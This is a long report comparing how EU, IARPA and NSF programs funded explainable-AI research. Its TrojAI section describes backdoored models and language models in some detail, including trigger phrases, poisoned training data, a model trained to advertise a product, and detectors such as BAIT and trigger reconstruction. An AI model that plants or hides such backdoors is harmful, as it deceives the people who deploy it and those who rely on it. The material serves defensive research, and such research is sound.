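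The researchers also examined problems with their own approach, including whether explanations can leak private data. They studied trust in a judge-advisor experiment with more than 200 health professionals. In this kind of experiment, people make a judgment, receive advice and then decide whether to revise their judgment. If a nurse first estimates a patient's risk at 40%, sees a system's estimate of 80% and settles on 60%, the nurse has moved halfway to the advice, giving it a weight of 0.5. A greater weight is an improvement only if the advice is right, so the experiment measures the advice's influence more directly than whether people trust it appropriately.

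The project's roughly 150 publications include some that were not about explanation, such as papers on traffic emissions, trade between Dutch industries and the causes of pancreatic cancer.

### One team or fifty

HumanE-AI-Net received nearly five times as much money and divided it differently, through "micro-projects" in which two or more partners worked together for one to four months on a paper, data set or demonstration. *Establishing a new era in human-AI collaboration* describes results including augmented reality glasses that show surgeons where a pancreatic tumor lies, a tool for analyzing air quality, and chatbots that help migrants deal with officials. The network also started an annual conference that has continued since the grant ended.

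Few of these results concern explanation. The network's main contribution to work on explanation in its first 18 months was a broader definition. According to CORDIS, its researchers wanted explainable and trustworthy systems to be ones that people "feel they understand and are comfortable trusting". The definition accounts for how users feel, but a fluent false explanation could meet it. DARPA's measure of user satisfaction has the same weakness.

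Giannotti's project therefore produced a more connected body of work on explanation than HumanE-AI-Net did, with each method building on earlier ones. The funding terms explain this difference fairly well, and they make the comparison a little unfair to HumanE-AI-Net. The Commission had asked it for a network with doctoral programs, links to industry and a shared research agenda, not for a method, and HumanE-AI-Net supplied much of this.

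Supporters of large consortia argue that a single laboratory rarely has access to lawyers, surgeons, social scientists and manufacturers. HumanE-AI-Net's coordinator, Paul Lukowicz, wanted designers to consider AI's effects on society from the start, so the network included experts in law and social science. The surgical glasses, for example, need several kinds of expertise. SPATIAL tested its software in four industrial pilots and wrote teaching materials on the ethical and legal sides of AI. TAILOR, HumanE-AI-Net and their partner networks founded a doctoral academy. The Commission itself argued that European AI research was scattered and needed critical mass.

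A single research group can also achieve this breadth. Giannotti's group worked with legal and ethical experts and health professionals, and 14 doctoral students wrote their theses on explainable AI. By comparison, NL4XAI, a network set up specifically for training, had places for 11 researchers.

TAILOR's figures support the usual complaint that consortia spread money thinly. The network had 54 partners in 20 countries. At the €12 million suggested in the call, the average partner would have received about €222,000 over four years, or €56,000 a year, which might not cover one full-time researcher. By comparison, Giannotti's grant was worth about €500,000 a year as originally planned.

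The TAILOR network produced more than 100 articles in its first 18 months, but only about one in seven involved two or more partners, based on the approximate counts in *Foundations of Trustworthy AI*. The pandemic prevented the partners from meeting in person during that period, so the share may have risen later.

Another complaint is that consortia produce frameworks instead of findings. SPATIAL's main outputs were a platform that applies existing kinds of tests and explanation methods to AI models, and COMPASS, a framework for communicating about AI. In its final report, the consortium said it had achieved all its deliverables and milestones, and listed 57 events, 12 newsletters and a four-episode podcast. These figures show the partners did what they had promised, but not whether the platform's explanations were correct or helped anyone. Findings are more likely to be in the project's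 38 papers.

The emphasis on frameworks has continued. In June 2026, the EU agency that manages many of these grants profiled six current projects in *EU-funded projects addressing the challenges of trustworthy AI*. AIXPERT is building a platform to make many types of AI model explainable, with trials in five fields, including health care, recruitment and education. FAITH is building a framework for assessing trustworthiness and will test it in seven fields, from robotics to active aging. The six projects together plan trials in 25 fields or scenarios. A framework that works in seven fields could be valuable to regulators, but each extra field leaves less money to test whether the explanations in any one field are true.

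Some consortia are more focused. XMANAI spent €6 million between November 2020 and April 2024 on explainable AI for manufacturing alone, according to EFFRA's *Explainable Manufacturing Artificial Intelligence*. EXTRA-BRAIN, another of the six projects profiled in 2026, is developing brain-inspired networks meant to be more explainable from the outset, an approach closer to Rudin's advice than to post hoc explanation.

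### The 2026 calls and the next budget

Horizon Europe's last work program, for 2026 and 2027, is worth €14 billion. About €678 million of that is for digital topics, according to Ideal-ist, a network that advises applicants. A draft of the program, *Digital, Industry and Space* (2025), still included the aim of "making AI safer and more trustworthy". But the AI topics in a call that closed in April 2026 were about applying AI. HaDEA's *Achieving open strategic autonomy in digital and emerging enabling technologies* (2026) lists one on AI agents for real-world applications and another on robots for industry and services.

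The Commission has also introduced more open topics, which give applicants more freedom to choose their approach. The *General Introduction* to the program keeps the same evaluation criteria for these topics. A consortium that wanted to study a model's internal workings might find it easier to fit an open topic, but it would still need a convincing plan for impact.

The next framework program will run from 2028 to 2034, and its budget is in dispute. The Commission proposed €175 billion. In June 2026, Cyprus, then chair of the Council of the EU, suggested just under €168 billion, according to News.at's *EU-Forschungsbudget* (2026). On November 10, the European Parliament's research committee voted for €200 billion and "strong budget guarantees" for the ERC, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026). Seven university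 associations also want at least €200 billion and want the first calls in January 2028, according to EUA's *Investing In What Makes Europe Strong* (2026).

The guarantees could matter as much to explainability research as the total. If the Commission's topics keep moving toward agents and robots, the ERC will be one of the few EU funders where researchers can propose explainability studies that officials haven't requested. All of this depends on the wider EU budget, which was still unsettled on November 25, when members of the European Parliament threatened to withhold approval unless it grew (Euronews, *MEPs warn Costa*, 2026).

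## From 2019: IARPA's TrojAI program and scoring by hidden test

In May 2019, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, published a solicitation for TrojAI, short for Trojans in Artificial Intelligence. The program aimed to help engineers detect attacks in completed AI systems before deployment, according to IARPA's fact sheet *TrojAI* (2024). Research began in 2020. A second phase, added in 2022, covered more kinds of models, as well as ways to remove a backdoor after finding it.

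In an example from NIST's *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, an attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them, labeled "speed limit sign", to the training data of a traffic-sign classifier. The finished classifier handles ordinary stop signs correctly but misclassifies those with a yellow square. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* describes a classifier that distinguishes soldiers from civilians but labels anyone wearing a military patch a civilian. Ordinary accuracy tests miss such behavior because the trigger rarely appears in normal use.

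### One number per model

IARPA concentrated on finished models because buyers often cannot see how a model was trained. Kiran Karra of Johns Hopkins APL, a laboratory that helped run the tests, said the best models are so expensive to train that people often buy them from third parties. The program mostly excluded searching training data for planted examples, so detection relied mainly on the model's weights, its outputs and its activations (the values of its internal units as it processes an input).

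For each model, a detector had to return the probability that the model contained a backdoor. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that the evaluators kept the test models secret partly so that nobody could find a backdoor by looking through inputs and outputs by hand.

TrojAI scored teams on how accurately their software classified models as clean or backdoored, whereas DARPA's Explainable AI program measured what people did with explanations. TrojAI researchers could therefore study a network's internals without building an interface or recruiting users. IARPA could also rank teams on identical problems, which DARPA never managed, but a team's score did not depend on whether anyone understood the backdoor.

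### Sealed models and a public leaderboard

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, ran the tests. NIST and its partners produced 19,264 models during the program, about half of them with backdoors. The first round, in June 2020, had 1,200 image classifiers. NIST released 1,000 of them for teams to develop their detectors, identifying which had backdoors, and kept 100 for a hidden test.

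Teams packaged their detectors as software and could submit a new version about every 12 hours. NIST ran each detector on one model at a time, on a machine without a network connection, and posted the average score on a public leaderboard. Teams without IARPA funding could also enter, though fewer outside researchers took part than the organizers had hoped.

A team that submits often enough can use its scores to adjust its detector to the hidden test. To check for this, NIST kept the last 100 models as a second hidden set, the holdout. In *TrojAI Round 1 Completion*, the organizers reported that several teams had also met the target on the holdout. The best entry came from a team called IceTorch.

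Later rounds moved on to language tasks, object detection, simulated agents, malware detection and large language models. The organizers also released fewer training models, in some cases only one clean and one backdoored, to encourage detectors that work from little data.

### Two ways to score a detector

The main score at first was cross-entropy loss. If y is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one, and p is the detector's probability, then

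loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

NIST averaged this over all the models, and a lower average was better. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores about 0.69. The target in early rounds was half that, 0.345.

Suppose a detector assigns backdoor probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 to two backdoored models, and 0.7 and 0.2 to two clean models. The four losses are 0.11, 0.51, 1.20 and 0.22, for an average of 0.51. The clean model that got 0.7 accounts for most of the total.

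The other score was the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The curve shows how many backdoored models a detector catches, and how many clean ones it wrongly flags, as the alarm threshold changes. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen clean one. In the example, there are four pairs of one backdoored and one clean model. The detector ranks three correctly but gives the backdoored model 0.6 and the clean one 0.7 in the fourth, so its AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

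A detector can do well on one score and badly on the other. If it assigns backdoor probabilities of 0.99 and 0.98 to two backdoored models and 0.97 and 0.96 to two clean ones, it has a perfect AUC but a cross-entropy of 1.69, far worse than guessing. Similarly, an Indiana University detector had an AUC of 0.71 and a cross-entropy of 6.19 in August 2020.

According to Reese and colleagues, teams spent significant time adjusting their probabilities and learned to cut off extreme values, which limited the penalty for a confident mistake. This improved their scores but did not help them find more backdoors. The program eventually made AUC the main score. But AUC does not set a threshold, so someone with a single suspicious model still has to decide what probability is too high.

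### Reconstructing the trigger

One family of detectors tries to work out what the trigger is. For an image classifier, the basic method is:

1. Take clean pictures of one class, such as stop signs, and choose another class as the attacker's possible target.
2. Add the same faint pattern to every picture.
3. Calculate how changing each pixel of the pattern would affect the probability of the target class, and adjust the pattern to raise it. Keep the pattern as small as possible.
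4. Repeat for other pairs of classes.
5. Flag the model if a small pattern turns nearly all the pictures of one class into another.

This is a search for a causal intervention that works suspiciously well. The idea came from earlier research, notably Neural Cleanse, which was slow because it optimized a pattern for every possible target. K-Arm, from a team led by Purdue University, works on one target at a time and prioritizes targets whose patterns are small or shrinking quickly. It cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier methods.

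Clean models can also have patterns that flip their answers, because they rely heavily on a few strong features. These "natural" triggers caused many false alarms. The Purdue team's Ex-Ray method checks whether a reconstructed pattern merely adds features that normally distinguish the two classes, and if so, treats the pattern as natural.

Text was harder because a word cannot change gradually as a pixel can. PICCOLO, also from Purdue, represents an unknown trigger word as a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary, and adjusts those probabilities gradually. It then tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to the most probable words. It can detect a trojan without recovering the exact trigger, which it often cannot do.

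### Looking for traces in the weights

The other main family of detection methods examines a model's weights without running the model. A team at the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) calculated statistics for each layer of the released models, such as the average and spread of the weights. The team then trained an ordinary classifier on these statistics to tell clean models from backdoored ones.

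Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, reasoned that if a trigger sends every input to one target class, the network must treat a much wider range of features as evidence for that class. In many networks, this leaves unusually large positive weights in the target's row of the final layer. To find such a row, the team added up the weights in each one and applied Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between an extreme value and its nearest neighbor by the full range. If nine of the sums range from 2 to 3 and the tenth is 8, Q is (8 − 3)/(8 − 2), or 0.83, which strongly suggests that the tenth is an outlier.

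Some teams used activations or gradients. A team led by SRI International found that in backdoored versions of the language model BERT, the trigger word draws the network's attention regardless of context. The team also studied agents that had to cross a simulated landscape without touching lava. Lava had a negative influence on a clean agent's decision to move toward it, but not on a backdoored agent's. A detector based on this difference had an AUC of 0.99, and 0.98 without any tuning when the lava moved to random positions.

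These findings partly explain how backdoors work, but the score did not require them. The ICSI classifier could do just as well without identifying a trigger or a mechanism. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that weight analysis gives only a probability that a model has a backdoor, with no direct evidence of it. The evaluators separately studied how to make detected backdoors understandable to people.

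### Results when the models changed

The table gives the best AUC that the final report lists for each family in selected rounds. A dash means that it lists none.

| Round | Task | Trigger reconstruction | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classification | 0.91 | — |
| February 2021 | Image classification | 0.93 | — |
| April 2021 | Sentiment of a text | 0.94 | — |
| August 2022 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
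| September 2022 | Image classification | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| February 2023 | Object detection | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| August 2023 | Question answering | — | 0.97 |
| Early 2024 | Malicious network traffic | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| April 2024 | Large language models | 1.00 | — |

The two object detection rounds show that a method could score well in one round and poorly in another. A simple classifier that used the weights directly had an AUC of 0.96 in the first round and 0.52, almost the same as guessing, in the second. The Purdue team pointed out that the first round had only two model designs and one data set, which suited classifiers trained on example models, while the second was more varied. Purdue's own trigger reconstruction method did much better than the classifier in the second round.

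Detection accuracy also depended on the type of trigger. In September 2022, some triggers were color filters over the whole picture, like those on Instagram, and others were small shapes. Accuracy fell by more than 20% on backdoored models without a filter trigger.

NIST and its partners also tested detectors from each of three image rounds on models from the other two. The organizers had changed the models between rounds, for instance by varying the training that protects models against deliberately misleading inputs in the December 2020 round, as Kulp-McDowall, a technical adviser to the program, announced at the time. Detectors that Arm and UC San Diego built for that round did well on its models but poorly on those from the rounds before and after. A team from Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers improved with each round, and its February 2021 detectors also did well on the August 2020 models.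 Repeated rounds apparently led at least one team to more general methods, although moving from images to language still required significant new work.

### What the score encouraged

The clearest effect of the rules was on speed. In the August 2022 round, trojan detectors had ten minutes per model, while several existing methods needed about 50 hours on average because an object detector has so many combinations of objects, locations and targets. The limit gave the Purdue team much more reason to build ODSCAN, which tries all the locations at once for a few steps, drops the unpromising ones and finishes in a few hundred seconds.

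The hidden test also exposed mistakes quickly. In February 2021, three submissions in a row from the Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers team did very well on the released models and badly on the hidden ones. Their next submission did worse on the released models but better on the hidden ones, and met the target. The evaluators found no sign that teams had fitted their detectors to the hidden test, since scores there were not much better than on the holdout.

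That check could not catch a detector that recognized a by-product of the process used to produce the models. The holdout models came from the same process as the others, so such a detector would pass on all three sets.

One such by-product appeared when the evaluators made backdoored models by further training a public one. The weights changed only slightly, and a detector could compare them with the original. The evaluators trained models from scratch where they could, but this was too expensive for large language models. Another by-product appeared in the first language-model round, where one trigger was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer". The model had seen it so often during the extra training that it completed the phrase after "mercury" alone, which made the backdoor very easy to find. A real attacker might leave the same trace, but a careful one could avoid it.

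Detectors may also have relied on less obvious cues, such as how a model was trained. In the August 2022 round, they correctly classified 94% of models trained for fewer than four passes through the data, but only 75% of the others. Another possible explanation is that backdoors are harder to find after longer training.

Some test sets had errors. Teams solved the March 2021 language round immediately, and some of its supposedly clean models turned out to be poisoned, so the evaluators left it out of their later analysis. According to a TrojAI notice (2021), the organizers then took the next round's leaderboard offline and generated new models after finding a bug. Automatic scoring depended on sound test models, and producing them was itself a research problem.

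### Large language models

The perfect scores in April 2024 came from a hidden test of just 12 models. One of the winning methods, Purdue's BAIT, looks for the attacker's planned response instead of the trigger. If a model has been trained to answer a trigger with a fixed sentence, the first word of that sentence often makes the rest very likely, even after an ordinary prompt. BAIT tries every entry in the model's vocabulary as the first word, follows the most likely continuations and flags the model if any of them stays highly probable throughout.

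BAIT, unchanged, again scored 1.00 on a revised version of the round. In a larger test on 125 language models, its average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five earlier methods the team had adapted. Three of the models were OpenAI's, which the team could train further through the company's service but could not inspect internally. BAIT was one of the program's best language-model detectors, and it can work from outputs alone, although the program had funded the inspection of weights and activations.

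But BAIT depends on a fixed response. The evaluators later built models that answer a question correctly and then advertise a fictional product, in different words each time. Attackers can also use a topic, such as computer science, as the trigger instead of a particular phrase. In their January 2026 report, Reese and colleagues concluded that such attacks and the number of possible inputs make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's largest models.

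Repairing models was no easier. In leaderboard results from late 2024, the top-ranked entry for language models left triggers working 66% of the time, compared with 76% for the organizers' example program. Another entry reduced this to 41%, but the models' score on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell from 59% to 25%, about the score expected from guessing.

Reese, the program's manager, expressed hope to AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, that the work would lead to a commercial antivirus system for AI models. The program's researchers have already tried their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks. Because those models have no confirmed backdoors, scanning them cannot show how well the detectors would work against a real attacker.

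## National Science Foundation grants and shared infrastructure, 2019 to 2026

NSF has usually let applicants decide what to study and how to judge their success, whereas IARPA ranked its teams on identical hidden tests. Before DARPA's program began, NSF had helped fund Rudin's rule lists and network dissection. From 2019 it ran two themed programs with private partners, and in 2024 it funded a shared service that lets researchers examine the internal workings of large language models.

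### What reviewers judge

Three to ten outside experts usually review each NSF proposal. They judge its intellectual merit and its broader impacts, meaning its benefits to society. Under the standard rules, reprinted in NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), they also consider whether the idea is original, whether the plan is sound and includes a way to assess success, and whether the team has the skills and resources to carry it out.

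Suppose a professor wants to study how a language model keeps track of who owns what in a story. Under DARPA's 2016 rules, the professor would have needed an intended user, an interface and a plan to test it on people. For an NSF grant, the professor could propose to identify the units involved and count the project a success if switching them off makes the model confuse the owners. Reviewers would decide whether that standard is sensible, but no evaluator would later compare the result with another team's. The proposal's broader impacts might be free course materials or safer AI systems.

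NSF tends to give scientific interest more weight than social benefit when it reviews proposals. The National Science Board, which sets NSF's policies, published a review of this process in 2025. In its survey of NSF staff, 61% of respondents gave more weight to intellectual merit, 34% weighed the two criteria equally and 5% gave more weight to broader impacts. Although 96% thought it was clear how to assess intellectual merit, only 53% thought so for broader impacts. The board recommended keeping both criteria and renaming the second "Societal Benefits". Giving more weight to intellectual merit suits research on a model's internal workings, which may interest other scientists long before it helps anyone make a decision.

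### Fairness in AI, with Amazon

NSF can also announce a theme and add its own criteria, as it did in 2019 with Fairness in Artificial Intelligence, a program it funded jointly with Amazon. NSF wrote that public acceptance of AI depends on being able to demonstrate qualities such as fairness, transparency and explainability. Explainability was one of several qualities, so an applicant could win money for reducing bias in speech recognition without explaining any model.

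In the 2021 call for its Fairness in Artificial Intelligence program with Amazon, NSF set project budgets at $600,000 to $1 million. Amazon's research website lists 13 winners from the program's last round. At those budgets, their projects would have cost $7.8 million to $13 million in total. NSF's public award records give lower figures because they leave out Amazon's share, according to NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*.

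One of the 13 awards, to Rudin's group at Duke University, was directly about interpretability. It funded methods that use decision trees and matching to guide the care of critically ill patients. Matching estimates the effect of a treatment by comparing each patient with very similar patients who did not receive it. A doctor can look at the matched patients and object if they differ in some important way, which is much harder to do with a neural network's estimate. The work built on Rudin's long-standing argument for models that need no separate explanation.

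Amazon's involvement drew criticism from the start. AIwire (2019) reported that skeptics feared large technology companies would have undue influence over standards for fair AI. NSF answered that Amazon had no part in choosing the winners. Henry Kautz, an NSF official, confirmed this in Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021), adding that the company sent its money separately and offered to consult with the researchers. This arrangement keeps the company from choosing projects, but it does less to limit its influence over their subjects, since a company can decide which themes to co-fund. NSF has since archived the program.

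### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, with Open Philanthropy

In February 2023, NSF announced $20 million over two years for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a program on AI systems that developers can show to be safe. Its partners were Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, two linked private funders. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the program. As in its partnership with Amazon, NSF made the funding decisions. The private funders could observe the review process and read unattributed reviews, but could not vote.

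Applicants could ask for up to $800,000 over three years, or up to $1.5 million over four years if they also experimented on an actual system with a machine-learned component. NSF mentioned interpretability in one sentence of the program's synopsis, writing that safety "may further require" new methods for reverse-engineering and interpreting models' internal logic to find unexpected behavior that black-box tests would miss.

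The scoring rules pointed elsewhere. Reviewers applied four extra criteria:

- **Components:** which parts of the system use machine learning, and why they are appropriate.
- **Rationale:** what safety means for the whole system, in plain language but precisely, and why it is critical.
- **Safety plan:** the conditions under which the system should be safe, and a technique for measuring how far it is.
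- **Validation:** a plan to check that the technique works, through simulation, prototypes or tests on real systems.

NSF returned proposals without review if they lacked a section on any of these. A team tracing how a language model does arithmetic would have had to connect the work to a safety property of a complete system, much as DARPA's bidders had to connect theirs to a user. NSF also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, which would have ruled out most of the backdoor research IARPA was funding at the time.

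NSF announced the first 11 projects, worth $10.9 million, and none was mainly about interpretability. A Princeton team planned to build a supervisor that watches a robot or self-driving car and intervenes when necessary. A Virginia project planned to generate rare but realistic traffic situations to find failures in driving software. Two projects were about generative AI, one at Harvard on mathematical assurances and one at UCLA and the University of Illinois on verifying safety constraints. The criteria explain this fairly well, because guarantees, monitoring and stress tests are direct ways to meet them. Applicants may also have submitted few interpretability proposals, perhaps for the same reason.

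### The gap that NDIF was meant to fill

NSF's largest contribution to interpretability was an infrastructure project, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). In May 2024, NSF announced $9 million for Northeastern University to build it. Inference here means running a trained model on an input to get an output. David Bau, whose earlier dissection work had received money from both NSF and DARPA, leads the project.

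University researchers could not examine the internal values of leading models from companies such as OpenAI and Google, which keep the weights secret and whose commercial services return a model's answer without those values. Other companies publish their weights, but the largest of these open-weight models are too big for most laboratories to run. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. A laboratory would need at least 11 high-end processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the model, and would also have to split the model among them and adapt its experiments to the split.

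*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 184 papers on the internal workings of open-weight language models and similar networks. The median model released to the public was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the papers in 2019 and 2020, and 10.3 times as large by 2024. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives about 25%.

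Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggested that researchers studied small models partly because of engineering and computing barriers. That is plausible, but researchers may also prefer small models because their mechanisms are easier to trace. If so, access to large models would change less than NSF hoped. The survey could not separate the two explanations, but repeating it after NDIF has operated for a few years would be a good test.

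### Partners and plans

The award, number 2408455, is a cooperative agreement, under which NSF stays more closely involved than it does with an ordinary grant. It runs from May 2024 to April 2028. Its official abstract, reproduced in HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, describes three planned components:

1. A national computing service that hosts the largest open models and lets many scientists share them.
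2. A free software library for writing experiments that inspect or change a model's computations. The same experiment should run on the shared service or on a scientist's own computer.
3. A training program with online modules, course materials and workshops around the country.

The computing power comes from DeltaAI, another NSF-funded project, at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The Public Interest Technology University Network, a group of 63 universities and colleges, is the partner for training. Bau compared the service to running an AI system inside an MRI scanner, except that the researcher can read every neuron at every moment, according to Northeastern University's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence*.

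### How a remote experiment runs

NNsight, the project's software library, extends PyTorch, the standard toolkit with which most researchers build neural networks. The researcher writes ordinary-looking code on a laptop, and the model runs elsewhere:

1. **Load an outline.** NNsight downloads a description of the model, including the names and sizes of its layers but none of its weights.
2. **Write the experiment.** The researcher refers to a value inside the model, such as the output of layer 16, and writes what to do with it. NNsight doesn't carry out these instructions yet. It records each one as a step in a graph, with links to show which steps need the results of others.
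3. **Attach the graph to the model.** Some links carry a value out of the model's own computation, and others put a changed value back. A value from a late layer can't feed into an earlier layer during the same run, because the computation would go in a circle.
4. **Send it.** With the setting "remote=True", NNsight converts the graph to a text format and sends it to NDIF.
5. **Run the model.** NDIF passes the graph to a copy of the model that is already in memory. If the model is split among several processors, each one receives the whole graph. When the computation reaches a layer that the researcher wants to change, NDIF assembles the complete values, applies the researcher's steps and lets the model continue.
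6. **Return the results.** NDIF sends back only the values that the researcher marked for saving.

The graph lets NDIF users share one model, because each user's changes last for one run and leave the model unchanged. Garçon, Anthropic's internal system for similar research, let researchers run any code inside a model, so each researcher needed a separate copy for safety.

### Moving the Louvre to Rome

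The paper by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues includes an example of a small causal intervention on Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights. The example uses two prompts, "The Louvre is located in the city of" and "The Colosseum is located in the city of". The model normally completes the first with "Paris".

As the model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers for every word or piece of a word. The researcher takes the list that an early layer produces for the last piece of "Colosseum" and writes it over the list for the last piece of "Louvre". The remaining layers then run as usual, and the model completes the Louvre prompt with "Rome". Researchers call this activation patching. In NNsight, the swap takes one line of code.

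A change of answer is a coarse measure, since it misses cases where the model merely becomes less sure of Paris. Researchers therefore often compare logits, the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next word. Let d be the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris". The odds of Rome against Paris are then e^d. The effect of the swap is

effect = (d after the swap − d for the Louvre prompt) / (d for the Colosseum prompt − d for the Louvre prompt)

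Suppose d is −6 for the untouched Louvre prompt, +7 for the Colosseum prompt and +4 after the swap. The effect is (4 + 6)/(7 + 6), or 0.77, so swapping one list of numbers moved the model 77% of the way from one answer to the other. The odds went from about 400 to 1 in favor of Paris to about 55 to 1 in favor of Rome.

This is good evidence that the copied numbers carry information about which building the prompt names, and that later layers use it to choose a city. It does not show whether that layer already represents the city or only the building. A researcher could learn more by repeating the swap at other layers and positions, and by copying numbers from an unrelated word as a control. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so testing ten positions in each would take 320 swaps.

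### How fast it is

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on a batch of 32 examples, once on their own server with four high-end processors and once through NDIF.

| Model | Own server: loading | Own server: experiment | NDIF: setup | NDIF: experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.99 s | 0.33 s | 0.52 s | 1.00 s |
| OPT 66B | 23.70 s | 1.89 s | 0.42 s | 2.74 s |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.62 s | 1.99 s | 0.70 s | 2.37 s |

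A single experiment on the 70-billion-weight model took about 3 seconds through NDIF, compared with 46 seconds on the server. NDIF was faster only because it keeps its models in memory, so users don't have to wait for them to load. Someone with a suitable server has to load the model only once, though, and each later experiment runs slightly faster there than through NDIF. By these figures, the server would catch up after about 114 experiments on the larger Llama model and after 9 on the smaller one. NDIF therefore mainly benefits researchers who don't have such a server.

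NDIF and Petals, an earlier system in which volunteers each host part of a model, were about equally fast at ordinary text prediction. NDIF was much faster at activation patching because it changes the model's internal values where the model runs, while Petals has to send them to the researcher's computer and back.

The researchers also simulated up to 100 simultaneous users of Llama 3.1 8B on one processor. The typical waiting time grew roughly in proportion to the number of users because the system handled requests one at a time. That would be tolerable for a class of students but frustrating for someone with thousands of runs to complete. A researcher can bundle many runs into one request, which reduces the communication needed but not the computing.

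### Who has taken it up

NDIF opened with a pilot program on Llama 3.1 405B and now offers free remote access to a selection of open models. Adoption of its software, NNsight, is easier to trace than discoveries made with the service. The developers of pyvene, another library for changing a model's internal values, made a version that runs on NNsight, and a widely used course for people entering AI safety research includes an NNsight tutorial.

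*nnterp* (2025) describes another tool built on NNsight. Model developers use different names for the same parts of their networks, so an experiment written for one model often fails on another. The tool standardizes these names across 21 model families, which makes it easier to check whether a finding about one model holds for others. In November 2025, its developers were still exploring how to run it through NDIF.

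NDIF's influence is clearest in Europe. *eDIF* (2025) describes a European computing cluster compatible with NDIF and based on NNsight. European researchers already had access to supercomputers such as LUMI and MareNostrum 5, but those machines were not set up for interactive work on a shared model. European researchers thus chose to copy a design funded by an American grant, although the EU had been funding its own explainability projects since 2018.

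NDIF's scientific return is less certain. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a federal program that gives researchers access to computing. *NAIRR at 2 years*, NSF's 2026 progress report on the program, describes results from some other projects but still describes NDIF as a project that will give researchers new insight into language models.

### What an infrastructure grant favors

Northeastern promised NSF a service, a library and training. NSF did not ask it to explain any particular behavior of a language model, so the university could deliver all three even if nobody used them to discover anything. If someone did make an important discovery with NDIF, most of the credit would go to the researcher who thought of the experiment.

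The grant helps mechanistic interpretability most because it lowers the cost of reading and changing models' internal values. It does much less for a study of whether loan applicants understand why they were refused, which needs participants more than computing power. It also steers researchers toward models with published weights, particularly those NDIF has chosen to host.

NDIF probably changes which models academics study more than which experiments they run. NNsight can express any experiment that a researcher could already write in PyTorch, and Bau's group was patching activations in 2022. A professor with one small server could already make an 8-billion-weight model place the Louvre in Rome, but could not do the same with a model fifty times larger. The case that NSF's money mattered is therefore stronger here than for most of the methods in earlier programs, which researchers might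 have developed anyway.

One objection is that $9 million would have paid for about nine projects of the average size in the first round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Nine teams with their own questions might have produced more findings than a service that still needed users. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues answered that researchers in other sciences pool money for shared instruments and facilities. The comparison holds if many groups use the service heavily, but if only a few do, renting computers for them would have been cheaper.

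### Closed models and running costs

NDIF does not include the models that most people use. When Northeastern announced the award, it acknowledged that researchers would have no access to ChatGPT or Gemini and would work with open models from companies such as Meta and Mistral. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argued that a company could offer the same kind of access without giving away its weights, because the researcher needs to receive only selected values. They encouraged commercial providers to do so. But a company has to weigh the scientific benefit against the risk to its trade secrets, and NSF's agreement with Northeastern gives NSF no way to compel a company to offer access.

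A technical limit affects open models too. Some fast methods of running a language model, such as Flash Attention, save memory by never storing the full table of how strongly each word draws on the others. *nnterp* notes that a researcher who wants to read that table has to use a slower method.

NDIF's award ends on April 30, 2028. Keeping the service running after that will require money for electricity, staff and eventually new processors. NDIF's code is free, so another university could run its own version, but the laboratories that need the service most are the least able to do so.

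### NSF's budget since 2025

NSF has become a less predictable funder since the award began. It made 8,377 grants in fiscal 2025, down 21%, according to AIMBE (2026), an association of biomedical engineers citing the agency's financial report. It also ended many existing grants early. Granted AI, a company that advises applicants, puts the unofficial count at 1,752. In April, APS News (2026) reported that new awards in fiscal 2026 were running behind even the previous year's.

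Congress had not cut the total by nearly as much. It gave NSF $8.75 billion for fiscal 2026 and kept the main research account at $7.1765 billion, the same as two years earlier. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, calculated that within that account, NSF's six older research directorates, which include computing, lost a combined 16% while a newer directorate for technology and partnerships gained 46%. The agency also withheld $1.4 billion that Congress had intended for research over the past year, about a fifth of its main research budget, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026).

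Although the administration named AI a priority, NSF's 2026 budget request included $284.54 million for AI in its computing directorate, down 17% from $342.18 million in fiscal 2024.

NSF (2025) also changed its merit review, telling staff in a December memo that most proposals would need only two reviews instead of three. It cited a smaller workforce and a backlog from a 43-day government shutdown. An NSF employee may write one of the two reviews if the agency can't find enough outside reviewers, and program officers can recommend an award without a panel discussion. NSF said outside review would remain a hallmark of its process, but this gives its program officers more of the discretion that DARPA's program managers have long had. The changes came a few months before the two agencies launched AI Forge together.

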